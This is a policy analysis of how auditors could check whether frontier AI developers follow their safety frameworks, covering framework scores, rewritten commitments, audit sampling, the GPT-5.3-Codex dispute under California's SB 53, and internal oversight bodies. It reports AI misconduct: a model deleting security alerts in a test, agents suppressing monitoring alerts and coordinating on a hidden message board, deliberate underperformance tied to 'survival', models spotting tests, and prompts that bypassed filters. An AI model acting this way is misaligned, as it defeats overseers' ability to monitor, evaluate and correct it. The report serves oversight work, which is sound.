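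Critics of SB 813 answered that developers already benefit commercially from certification, because customers and public bodies are more likely to trust a certified product. They also thought the legal protection was far too generous for what developers had to do. A certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and a certified developer has little reason to do more than the certificate requires. Illinois has since made audits compulsory, with the support of two of the companies that will have to pay for them, which weakens the case for offering a reward.

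Ball responds to concerns about victims by arguing that lawsuits already serve them badly. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. The federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%. This is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation scheme, but his seven-point proposal does not include one. People harmed by a user's misuse of a certified model would lose their claim against the developer and would have no fund to compensate them.

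Since 1957, Congress has capped what operators of US nuclear plants can owe after an accident. In return, operators must carry insurance and, under later amendments, contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's policy covers. Injured people can therefore claim from a fund much larger than any single policy, although the fund also has a limit. Frontier AI developers could be offered a similar exchange, with each developer's contribution depending on how well it had implemented its safety framework.

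## What audit evidence would show that a framework is followed

An insurer setting a developer's premium, a Californian jury or an Italian judge would need to know whether the developer follows its safety framework. Auditors ask whether a control, as written, would prevent or detect the problem it addresses (design effectiveness) and whether staff applied it consistently over a period (operating effectiveness). American prosecutors make a similar distinction when they ask whether a compliance programme is well designed and whether it works in practice.

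A control can be well designed and still not be followed. For example, a rule that a second engineer must confirm that a test network is cut off from the internet gives no protection at weekends if nobody does the check then. A rule can also be followed perfectly but be too vague to prevent anything, such as one saying that managers will "consider appropriate precautions".

### Commitments that a company could break

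An auditor can test a commitment only if the company could break it. xAI writes in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are serious enough, so it complies whether or not it shuts anything down. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to evaluating its models every three months, or when their performance has grown sixfold. If Naver went half a year without an evaluation, anyone with access to its logs could show that it had broken the commitment.

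Both examples come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The study compared the frameworks of twelve companies with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The study excluded research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, because those may describe something a company did only once.

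Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, with 24%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Score if a company copied the best commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
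| Risk identification | Which risks the company looks for, and how it expects them to cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and which thresholds follow from that | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Its safeguards, and how it checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, probably because companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks or airlines but mostly haven't. Even the best commitments on risk analysis are weak, which may mean that nobody has worked out good methods yet.

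Scores were especially low in three areas. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and none scored above 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against a model escaping its developer's control was 6%.

The lack of measurable targets is a more immediate problem for auditors. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its misuse safeguards, such as the maximum share of attempts to trick the model that may succeed. Without such a standard, an auditor can confirm that a filter exists but cannot say whether it is good enough under the company's own rules.

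These percentages measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short framework scores badly. A company can also earn credit for having a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model will reach it. SaferAI acknowledges both limits and describes its criteria as an aspiration that no developer yet meets. It also notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on evaluation results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing them.

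### Commitments that a company can rewrite

Even a specific commitment is worth little if the company can delete it when it becomes inconvenient. One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for an outsider to check whether the right people met.

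The timing of a change can matter as much as its content. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. This broke no commitment, because the document was only a draft. But an auditor who read only the final version would not know that the company had once thought such a model needed special treatment.

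Anthropic made the best-known change. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a commitment to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

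Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This has some merit, because a pause by one company does not remove the risk from its rivals' models. However, every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The commitment had also been weaker than it looked, because the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

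Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic credit for explaining itself at length, which they did not find xAI or Google DeepMind doing. A published explanation lets outsiders judge whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or only because the rule was burdensome. But the explanation does not restore the protection. An auditor who finds full compliance with the third version has confirmed less than one who found it with the second.

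An auditor has to establish which version of the framework was in force when each decision was made, and should report any commitment the company has removed since the last audit. If a developer deletes a weekly testing rule on Monday and releases an untested model on Tuesday, the auditor should report that the release complied with the current framework but would have breached the previous version.

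A developer may also have more than one framework document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can put ambitious promises in one document and legal commitments in another, so an audit under California's SB 53 has to begin by identifying which document the statute makes binding.

### Records for each step

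If the commitments are clear enough, the auditor can check whether staff kept them. The table follows the steps for a model, from setting a threshold to handling an incident.

| Step | Record that would prove it | Who could falsify it | How an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set | Dated and approved text of the threshold, with the test score that counts as reaching it | Evaluation staff who move the pass mark after seeing results | Compare the document's edit history with the time of the first test |
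| Model tested | Raw logs of every run, with the exact model version and settings | Staff who keep only convenient runs, or a model that can reach the logs | Match the logs to records of computer use, and repeat some tests |
| Result judged | The report that the decision-makers received, their minutes and any dissent | Whoever summarised the results for them | Recalculate the results from the raw logs, and interview dissenters alone |
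| Safeguard applied | History of the live system's settings, and tests of the live system | Engineers who can change the settings | Send prohibited requests to the public product |
| Release approved | Signed decision with a time, conditions and reasons | Managers who backdate an approval | Compare the approval with the first customer traffic |
| Incident handled | Dated entries for discovery, containment, cause and repair | The team at fault, by playing down the incident or never recording it | Start from outsiders' complaints and look for each one in the log |

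Some developers have promised to keep many of these records. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report. If a model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report describes how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, and OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. An auditor could ask for the two reports and the decision on any major release, and any missing document would count as a finding.

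The most trustworthy records are those that the people being audited cannot edit and that someone else keeps for another purpose. An evaluation team could delete an embarrassing run from its own folder, but the data centre's records would still show that the computers were in use at the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a coding model, describes tests in which the model tries to break into a simulated network. The model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if one succeeds, so removing the log of a single successful attempt could turn a pass into a fail. In another hacking test, staff ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. This may be harmless, but an auditor would ask which six were missing and whether anyone had seen their results before leaving them out.

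Raw logs also record details that a score leaves out. According to the system card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a scenario in which it had to evade a network's defences. In early attempts, the model set off the alarms, found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and then reached its target. After OpenAI closed that route, the model failed the scenario. OpenAI described the episode in its text, but the results table lists only "fail". Someone who read only the table would miss the more worrying finding, that the model could destroy evidence of what it had done.

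This is why the table lists the model among those who could falsify a log. The danger now extends beyond simulations. According to the Associated Press, the agents whose behaviour OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 could suppress alerts in the company's internal monitoring. A developer can reduce the risk by immediately copying logs to storage that no agent can alter. An auditor should check which people and systems have permission to write to that storage, then try to change an entry.

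Results close to a pass mark need particular attention. OpenAI decided that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of its High level for cybersecurity because it did not operate consistently enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. If that difference decided which model reached the High level, the auditor needs a document, written before staff had seen either score, that set the pass mark between the two. OpenAI's framework calls for setting pass marks in advance, so the document should exist.

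For safeguards, auditors often mainly need to check what happened after the launch. OpenAI's testers found six prompts that reliably bypassed its cyber monitoring system across all the harmful requests they tried. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another such technique in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' findings should not block the release because it had other safeguards, and said it would fix the weaknesses. An auditor returning three months later could ask when OpenAI fixed them and try the same prompts again.

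Incident handling is the hardest step to check because a log contains only what somebody noticed. OpenAI learned about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, so an auditor who read every entry in OpenAI's incident log before then would not have found it. Customer complaints, security researchers' reports and warnings from other companies are therefore a better place to start than the log.

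### Overrides, delays, budgets and sanctions

A company can produce all these records and still treat its framework as a formality. The best evidence that it takes the framework seriously comes from times when it followed the framework to its own disadvantage.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject. A useful register of overrides would record the date, the advice, who rejected it and why, and what happened afterwards. An empty register is hard to interpret because the leaders may have accepted good advice every time, or the group may have learned to recommend what the leaders wanted. Early drafts of the group's recommendations would help an auditor tell which happened, especially if several recommendations changed from delay to release between drafts.

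A delayed release is harder to fake than a policy because it costs money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused one stage of training the latest models it intended to release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. A real pause leaves an order to stop, a revised schedule and computers that were idle or doing other work. An auditor would still have to ask why the pause happened, since a company might cite safety when the cause was a chip shortage. This pause also came after the Hugging Face attack. A delay that the framework triggered before anything went wrong would be stronger evidence that the framework worked.

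Budgets show whether staff had the resources to do the work they recorded. OpenAI reported that outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the cyber monitoring system used with GPT-5.3-Codex, which is nearly a year of full-time work for two people. Invoices or timesheets could confirm that figure. An auditor would also compare spending with workload. If a developer doubled its number of releases and kept the same five evaluators, it should be able to explain how they tested twice as many models, since they may have automated the work or stopped reading the transcripts.

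The last kind of evidence is what happened to people who broke the rules. OpenAI's framework commits the company to tracking possible violations, investigating them and taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The auditor would check each report, how long the investigation took and whether anything changed. Cases involving senior staff deserve the most attention, because senior staff are the most able to break the rules. If an engineer received a warning for skipping a test, and a vice-president who skipped the same test received a bonus, the company is not enforcing the rule against senior staff. A developer relying on Italy's compliance defence would need this evidence anyway, because Decree 231 requires a disciplinary system.

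### How many cases an auditor needs to examine

When a control operates thousands of times a year, an auditor can check a sample. Suppose a developer's framework requires a person to watch every test of a hacking agent, and the developer ran 10,000 such tests last year. The auditor picks 25 tests at random and finds that a person watched each one.

If a share p of all tests went unwatched, the chance that all 25 sampled tests were watched is (1 − p)^25. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 11%. If all 25 were watched, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 11% of tests went unwatched. More generally, if n sampled cases show no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

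| Cases examined, with no failures | Highest failure rate still possible | Unwatched tests in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | About 4,500 |
| 25 | 11% | About 1,130 |
| 59 | 5% | About 500 |
| 299 | 1% | About 100 |

Even if all 25 sampled tests were watched, more than a thousand others could have been unwatched. Finding one unwatched test in a sample of 59, rather than none, raises the highest plausible rate of unwatched tests from 5% to about 8%.

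The calculation is valid only if the auditor, not the developer, chooses the cases at random from a complete list of tests. The auditor may also want separate samples for the most dangerous models and for nights and weekends, since a low overall failure rate could hide a high one in those groups. Because the records are digital, a program can often check all 10,000 for the name of a monitor. The auditor can then use a sample to check whether the monitors were paying attention.

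Auditors have to examine every major release rather than a sample, because a developer has only a few each year. If a developer had four and skipped its safety review for one, an auditor who examined two at random would miss the violation half the time.

An auditor who finds that a developer followed its framework in four out of four releases can report that record, but it is weak evidence about the fifth. Treated as a sample of the developer's habits, four releases without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. To be confident about the next release, the auditor has to look at how the controls work, for example whether the release software blocks a model from being published until two named people have approved it.

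### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had failed to follow its own framework and had therefore violated California's SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Almost all the relevant wording is public, so the case shows how much an outsider can determine without internal records.

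The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. For a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place.

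OpenAI replied that it did not need them. In its view, the requirement applies only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

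The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the requirements does not mention autonomy. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it, and that a model unable to act alone for long poses little of that risk.

However, The Midas Project has the better argument on the text. The requirement is already limited to large-scale internal deployment, so its drafters knew how to add a condition and did not add this one. Another table in the framework covers long-range autonomy and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is also High in any category. If OpenAI's reading were correct, the cybersecurity requirement would add little to what that table already calls for.

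The passage was not entirely clear to outsiders even before the dispute. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the same interpretation as the Midas Project later did, but qualified it with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents after the launch and saw no ambiguity. He thought OpenAI should have either followed its plan or changed it before releasing the model.

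If OpenAI's reading is right, the next question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular gave the model realistic attacks with many stages, it completed none of them.

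OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but it concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards even though it could not properly measure autonomy. The framework may permit this difference, but an auditor would want to see who decided on it and why.

OpenAI cannot easily argue that it met the disputed standard anyway. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed that use after it had happened. OpenAI accepts in the system card that this would not have been adequate for the report the framework requires.

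The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation is publicly known. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

A few internal documents would probably settle the matter:

- **Drafts of the April 2025 framework.** If they made the requirement depend on autonomy, OpenAI's reading is not an afterthought. If staff were planning these safeguards for every model with High cyber capability, the Midas Project is right about what the company promised.
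- **The Safety Advisory Group's record of its decision.** It should contain the results of the substitute tests, the pass marks and when the group set them, and any objections.
- **Messages about the ambiguity.** OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was unclear. If staff noticed weeks before the launch, they had time to amend the framework. If they noticed only after finding that the safeguards were not ready, the new reading looks convenient.
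- **Logs of internal use.** The requirement covers only large-scale internal deployment, so the number of staff and agents using the model, and what they could reach with it, also matters.

The dispute began with a design flaw. A reviewer in 2025 could have asked what triggered the requirement and had OpenAI add a sentence to make that clear. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

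### Evidence that proves little

Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it. Skansen, a British refurbishment firm, was convicted over a bribe even though it had displayed its policy on honest dealing on the office wall.

A developer's own summary is somewhat better evidence. The published account of the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is a shortened version of an internal report, and OpenAI says it left out details that might help attackers. That is a good reason, but readers can't tell whether it also left out something embarrassing. Admissions in such a summary deserve more weight than assurances. OpenAI had little to gain by disclosing that its internal monitoring was inadequate for a Safeguards Report or that testers had bypassed its filters, so those statements are probably true. Its claim that the remaining safeguards reduced the risk enough needs outside support.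 The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* goes further and objects that developers write the standards as well as the assessments.

California has a similar complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas. The state alleges that they included "self-serving blog posts" and "high-level descriptions of select security incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Letting a company select its own evidence is a problem because a description of five well-handled incidents does not help an auditor who has no list of the others.

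Test results can mislead even if everyone involved is honest. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave unusually well, in which case even an accurate log of the test would be poor evidence of what the model can do.

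GPT-5.3-Codex showed signs of this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI relies on tests in these subjects to decide whether a model needs safeguards, although it was already treating this model as High in them.

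An auditor can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the model's reasoning during tests and by comparing its test behaviour with its behaviour in ordinary work, though neither method is certain. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex mixed far more non-English words into its reasoning than earlier models had, which makes the reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance or assuming a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability. For each affected test, the auditor should be able to find a record of which response staff chose and how it changed the result.

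## Whether an internal safety team can be an independent overseer

Most people who could catch a developer violating its own safety framework work for that developer. Companies tend to call them all the safety team, although they do different jobs. Some build safeguards, such as a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Others check the safeguards, for instance by trying to trick the filter. Overruling management is a separate job that requires the authority to block a release the chief executive wants.

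A developer can employ hundreds of good engineers and testers and still have nobody who can overrule management. If a tester at such a developer reports a dangerous flaw, the executives planning the launch can ignore the warning.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often divide this work using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line, made up of specialists such as compliance officers and risk managers, advises the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, examines how well everyone else manages risk and reports to the board of directors.

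*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applied the model to AI companies. In a research laboratory, the senior researcher in charge of a project would have first-line responsibility for its risks. The engineers who build a filter would also be in the first line, while a separate team that attacks the filter would normally be in the second. Internal audit would check whether that team tried the right attacks and whether anyone fixed the flaws it found.

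According to the IIA, second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", even if they report to the board, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Much of what frontier developers call safety work is in this position. The IIA published a revised Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, by the accounting firm CRI, reports that the revision also covers outsourcing and overlapping responsibilities.

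The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that second-line staff may see only what the first line shows them, and that several layers of oversight can leave everyone assuming that someone else is in charge. The evidence for internal audit is slightly better. A survey of audit heads at 37 multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, though the perceived decline may not be real.

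### The argument for internal audit at AI companies

Outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal audit would help to close this information gap. For example, if the head of risk told the board that a new model was unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, the head of internal audit would tell the board whether the tests behind that claim were sound.

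Schuett's example of what can go wrong is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. He returned within days, and most of those directors left. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome, but the episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows.

Internal auditors could also attend meetings, interview people and read documents to check whether staff follow the safety framework. Schuett thinks this is necessary because pausing a model is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to find its safeguards adequate. An engineer whose manager had threatened to fire her for raising concerns could take those concerns to internal audit, which would report to the board.

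He accepts that internal audit slows companies down, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing, and also using outside reviewers. He found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function for this work, although he had noted in 2022 that big technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft had internal auditors.

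*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance, all of which an internal team could carry out. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay current the longest, because committees change more slowly than models. But an auditor who reads only committee papers can miss a practical failure. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet attackers exploited a known software flaw it had left unpatched.

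Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Most companies audit their riskiest areas once a year, while frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. An annual audit of a model's safeguards could be three models out of date before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping annual audits for governance and adding reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

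### Tests of independence

A reviewer's independence depends largely on what could happen to them after they object to a release. For an internal body, five questions cover most of it:

- **Who appoints and dismisses its members?** If the chief executive can remove them, they have a reason to avoid a fight with the chief executive. The IIA wants the board to hire and fire the head of internal audit.
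- **Who sets its budget and its members' pay?** Pay includes shares, which are often worth more than salary at a frontier developer.
- **Which records can it open unasked?** A body that must request each document learns only about the problems it already suspects.
- **Can it stop a release?** If it can only advise, its objections may end up in a file.
- **To whom does it report?** A report that goes to the executive responsible for the launch can stop there.

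Share ownership is an easily overlooked conflict of interest. Suppose a safety manager owns $5 million of the company's shares, and a two-month delay would reduce their value by 2%. The delay would cost her $100,000. If releasing on time carries a 1% risk of a disaster that halves the share price, her expected loss is $25,000. She would be better off financially approving the release, even if the disaster would hurt thousands of people, because most of that harm would fall on others.

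Internal auditors should not have the power to stop a release. The IIA says they must not make management's decisions, since they would then have to audit their own choices. A board committee or another body above management can hold that power, and the auditors can give it the evidence it needs to decide.

### Why a team cannot review its own safeguards

Suppose a team has spent six months building a filter against requests for help with weapons. The team's manager sets the pass mark, her staff test the filter, and she sends the results to the executive who chose the launch date and decides her promotion. The manager can open her own team's records but not those of the team that monitors customers, and she cannot delay the launch. This arrangement fails all five tests.

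A team that reviews its own safeguard would be a poor check even if everyone on it were honest. People who design a filter will mostly test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. They may also be slow to see a flaw that would mean discarding six months of work. The IIA therefore expects internal auditors not to vouch for anything they run or recently ran. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for safety engineers who become auditors, although this is awkward in a field where the person best qualified to review a safeguard is often the one who built it.

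A separate testing team solves the problem of blind spots, but it is not independent of management if executives can dissolve it. OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company. The last was its Preparedness team, dissolved shortly before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company may have had good reasons, and the staff may have continued the same work elsewhere.

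### How the companies' oversight bodies compare

The table applies the tests to the main bodies at four developers. "Not public" means that the company has not published a clear rule.

| Body | Who appoints it | Budget and pay | Records | Power to stop a release | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The for-profit company must supply reasonable resources, but no dedicated staff are publicly known | The chair receives what the for-profit's board receives, and the nonprofit can request more | Yes | The nonprofit's board |
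| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Salary and shares from the company | Wide access, because the officer oversees the safety policy | Shared with the chief executive under the policy's second version | The chief executive, and the board on serious breaches |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees own no shares in Anthropic | Notice of certain major decisions | No, but it can elect most of the board | No one in management |
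| Google DeepMind's review bodies | The company | Members are employees | Not public | Not public | Management |
| Meta's review of frontier models | The company | Members are employees | Not public | Yes, but the decision belongs to company leaders | Management |

Anthropic splits power over releases and independence from the company between its Responsible Scaling Officer and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer knows the models well and takes part in decisions about them, but is an employee. Jared Kaplan, who took over the post in 2024, is also one of the company's founders and so has a large financial stake in it. The trustees have no such stake, but they cannot stop a particular release. They can elect directors, who could replace the chief executive. This might change how Anthropic behaves over several years, but it would be too slow to affect an imminent launch. A large enough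 majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind's framework no longer names the internal councils that would review a dangerous model, so an outsider can't apply the tests to them. Meta's 2025 framework gave the final decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more testing or demand stronger safeguards. Those leaders answer to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. He also controls most of the shareholders' votes, so an appeal over his head to Meta's board would go to people he can replace.

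On paper, OpenAI's committee comes closest to being an independent overseer. Outsiders also know the most about it, because OpenAI had to negotiate the committee's powers with two state governments.

### What OpenAI promised California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and kept it under the original nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have opposed the change. California agreed not to object in exchange for commitments, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published as a memorandum of understanding.

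Several of OpenAI's commitments concern the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its job includes reviewing the group's safety practices in developing and deploying models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit's board but may attend all of its meetings. He receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any additional information it gets about AI safety. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.

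The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. It therefore doesn't have to settle disputes about the framework's wording before acting. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, it could have demanded protections against misalignment whichever side had read the framework correctly. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

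The memorandum also requires the for-profit's board, when deciding safety and security matters, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's directors therefore cannot defend a risky release as good for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary company could.

The extent of these powers before a release is less clear. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. The committee oversees development, and an order to stop a test would arguably count as a safeguard, but the memorandum mentions only halting a release. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined "safety and security" and asked the company to publish the contract and the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

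### The same directors on both boards

The committee reports to the nonprofit's board. In summer 2026, every member of that board except Kolter also sat on the for-profit's board. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the for-profit's directors, so it could dismiss a board that ignored safety, but nearly all the nonprofit's board members would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves.

OpenAI had agreed to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit board. On 9 September 2026, some weeks before the deadline, it chose Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. He has expertise that most company directors lack. But nine of the nonprofit board's eleven members still sit on the for-profit company's board too. The other two can raise objections, but they need at least four more votes to win.

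*OpenAI Report Card* concluded that the appointment met the minimum requirement. However, the California memorandum promises that a "current" nonprofit director will serve only on the nonprofit board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer would not satisfy it. Delaware's version is simpler and requires two directors who do not sit on the for-profit board, including the committee's chair, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

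Directors' outside business interests also complicate the question of independence. Not For Private Gain pointed out that two directors appointed to both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges that another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. D'Angelo was on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI reorganised it in 2024. None of this proves that a director put money before safety. But the for-profit's board decides which of its own members count as independent, and the for-profit's compliance officer and outside lawyers train directors each year on their conflicting duties.

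One advantage of the overlap is that directors on both boards bring what they learn at the company to the nonprofit. A wholly separate board would have to rely more on formal requests. But Kolter's right to attend meetings shows that a director can get the information without voting on both boards.

### Whether the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee takes action is Kolter's own testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's questions or requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

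This suggests that the committee's power is real, and developers rarely disclose such things under oath. But the evidence is thin. A request is weaker than an order, even if the company complies, and Kolter, as the coalition quotes him, doesn't say which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed before their release. Management may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse. The minutes of the two decisions would help an auditor tell which.

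The Hugging Face attack raises harder questions about internal oversight. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed that weekend.

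It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before July. If nobody did, its power to stop a release was of little use, because its members did not know there was anything to stop. If they knew and let the tests continue, they made a bad decision. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. The committee is poorly placed to do this, because the investigation would have to examine the committee's own conduct.

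The committee's members are part-time directors. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to use the for-profit's staff, research and technology free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. A committee without its own staff will usually depend on summaries written by the people it supervises.

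OpenAI's published rules do not reflect the committee's current powers either. The coalition notes that the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's right to impose safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI, like Anthropic before it, published a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework. That document leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's role under the Preparedness Framework.

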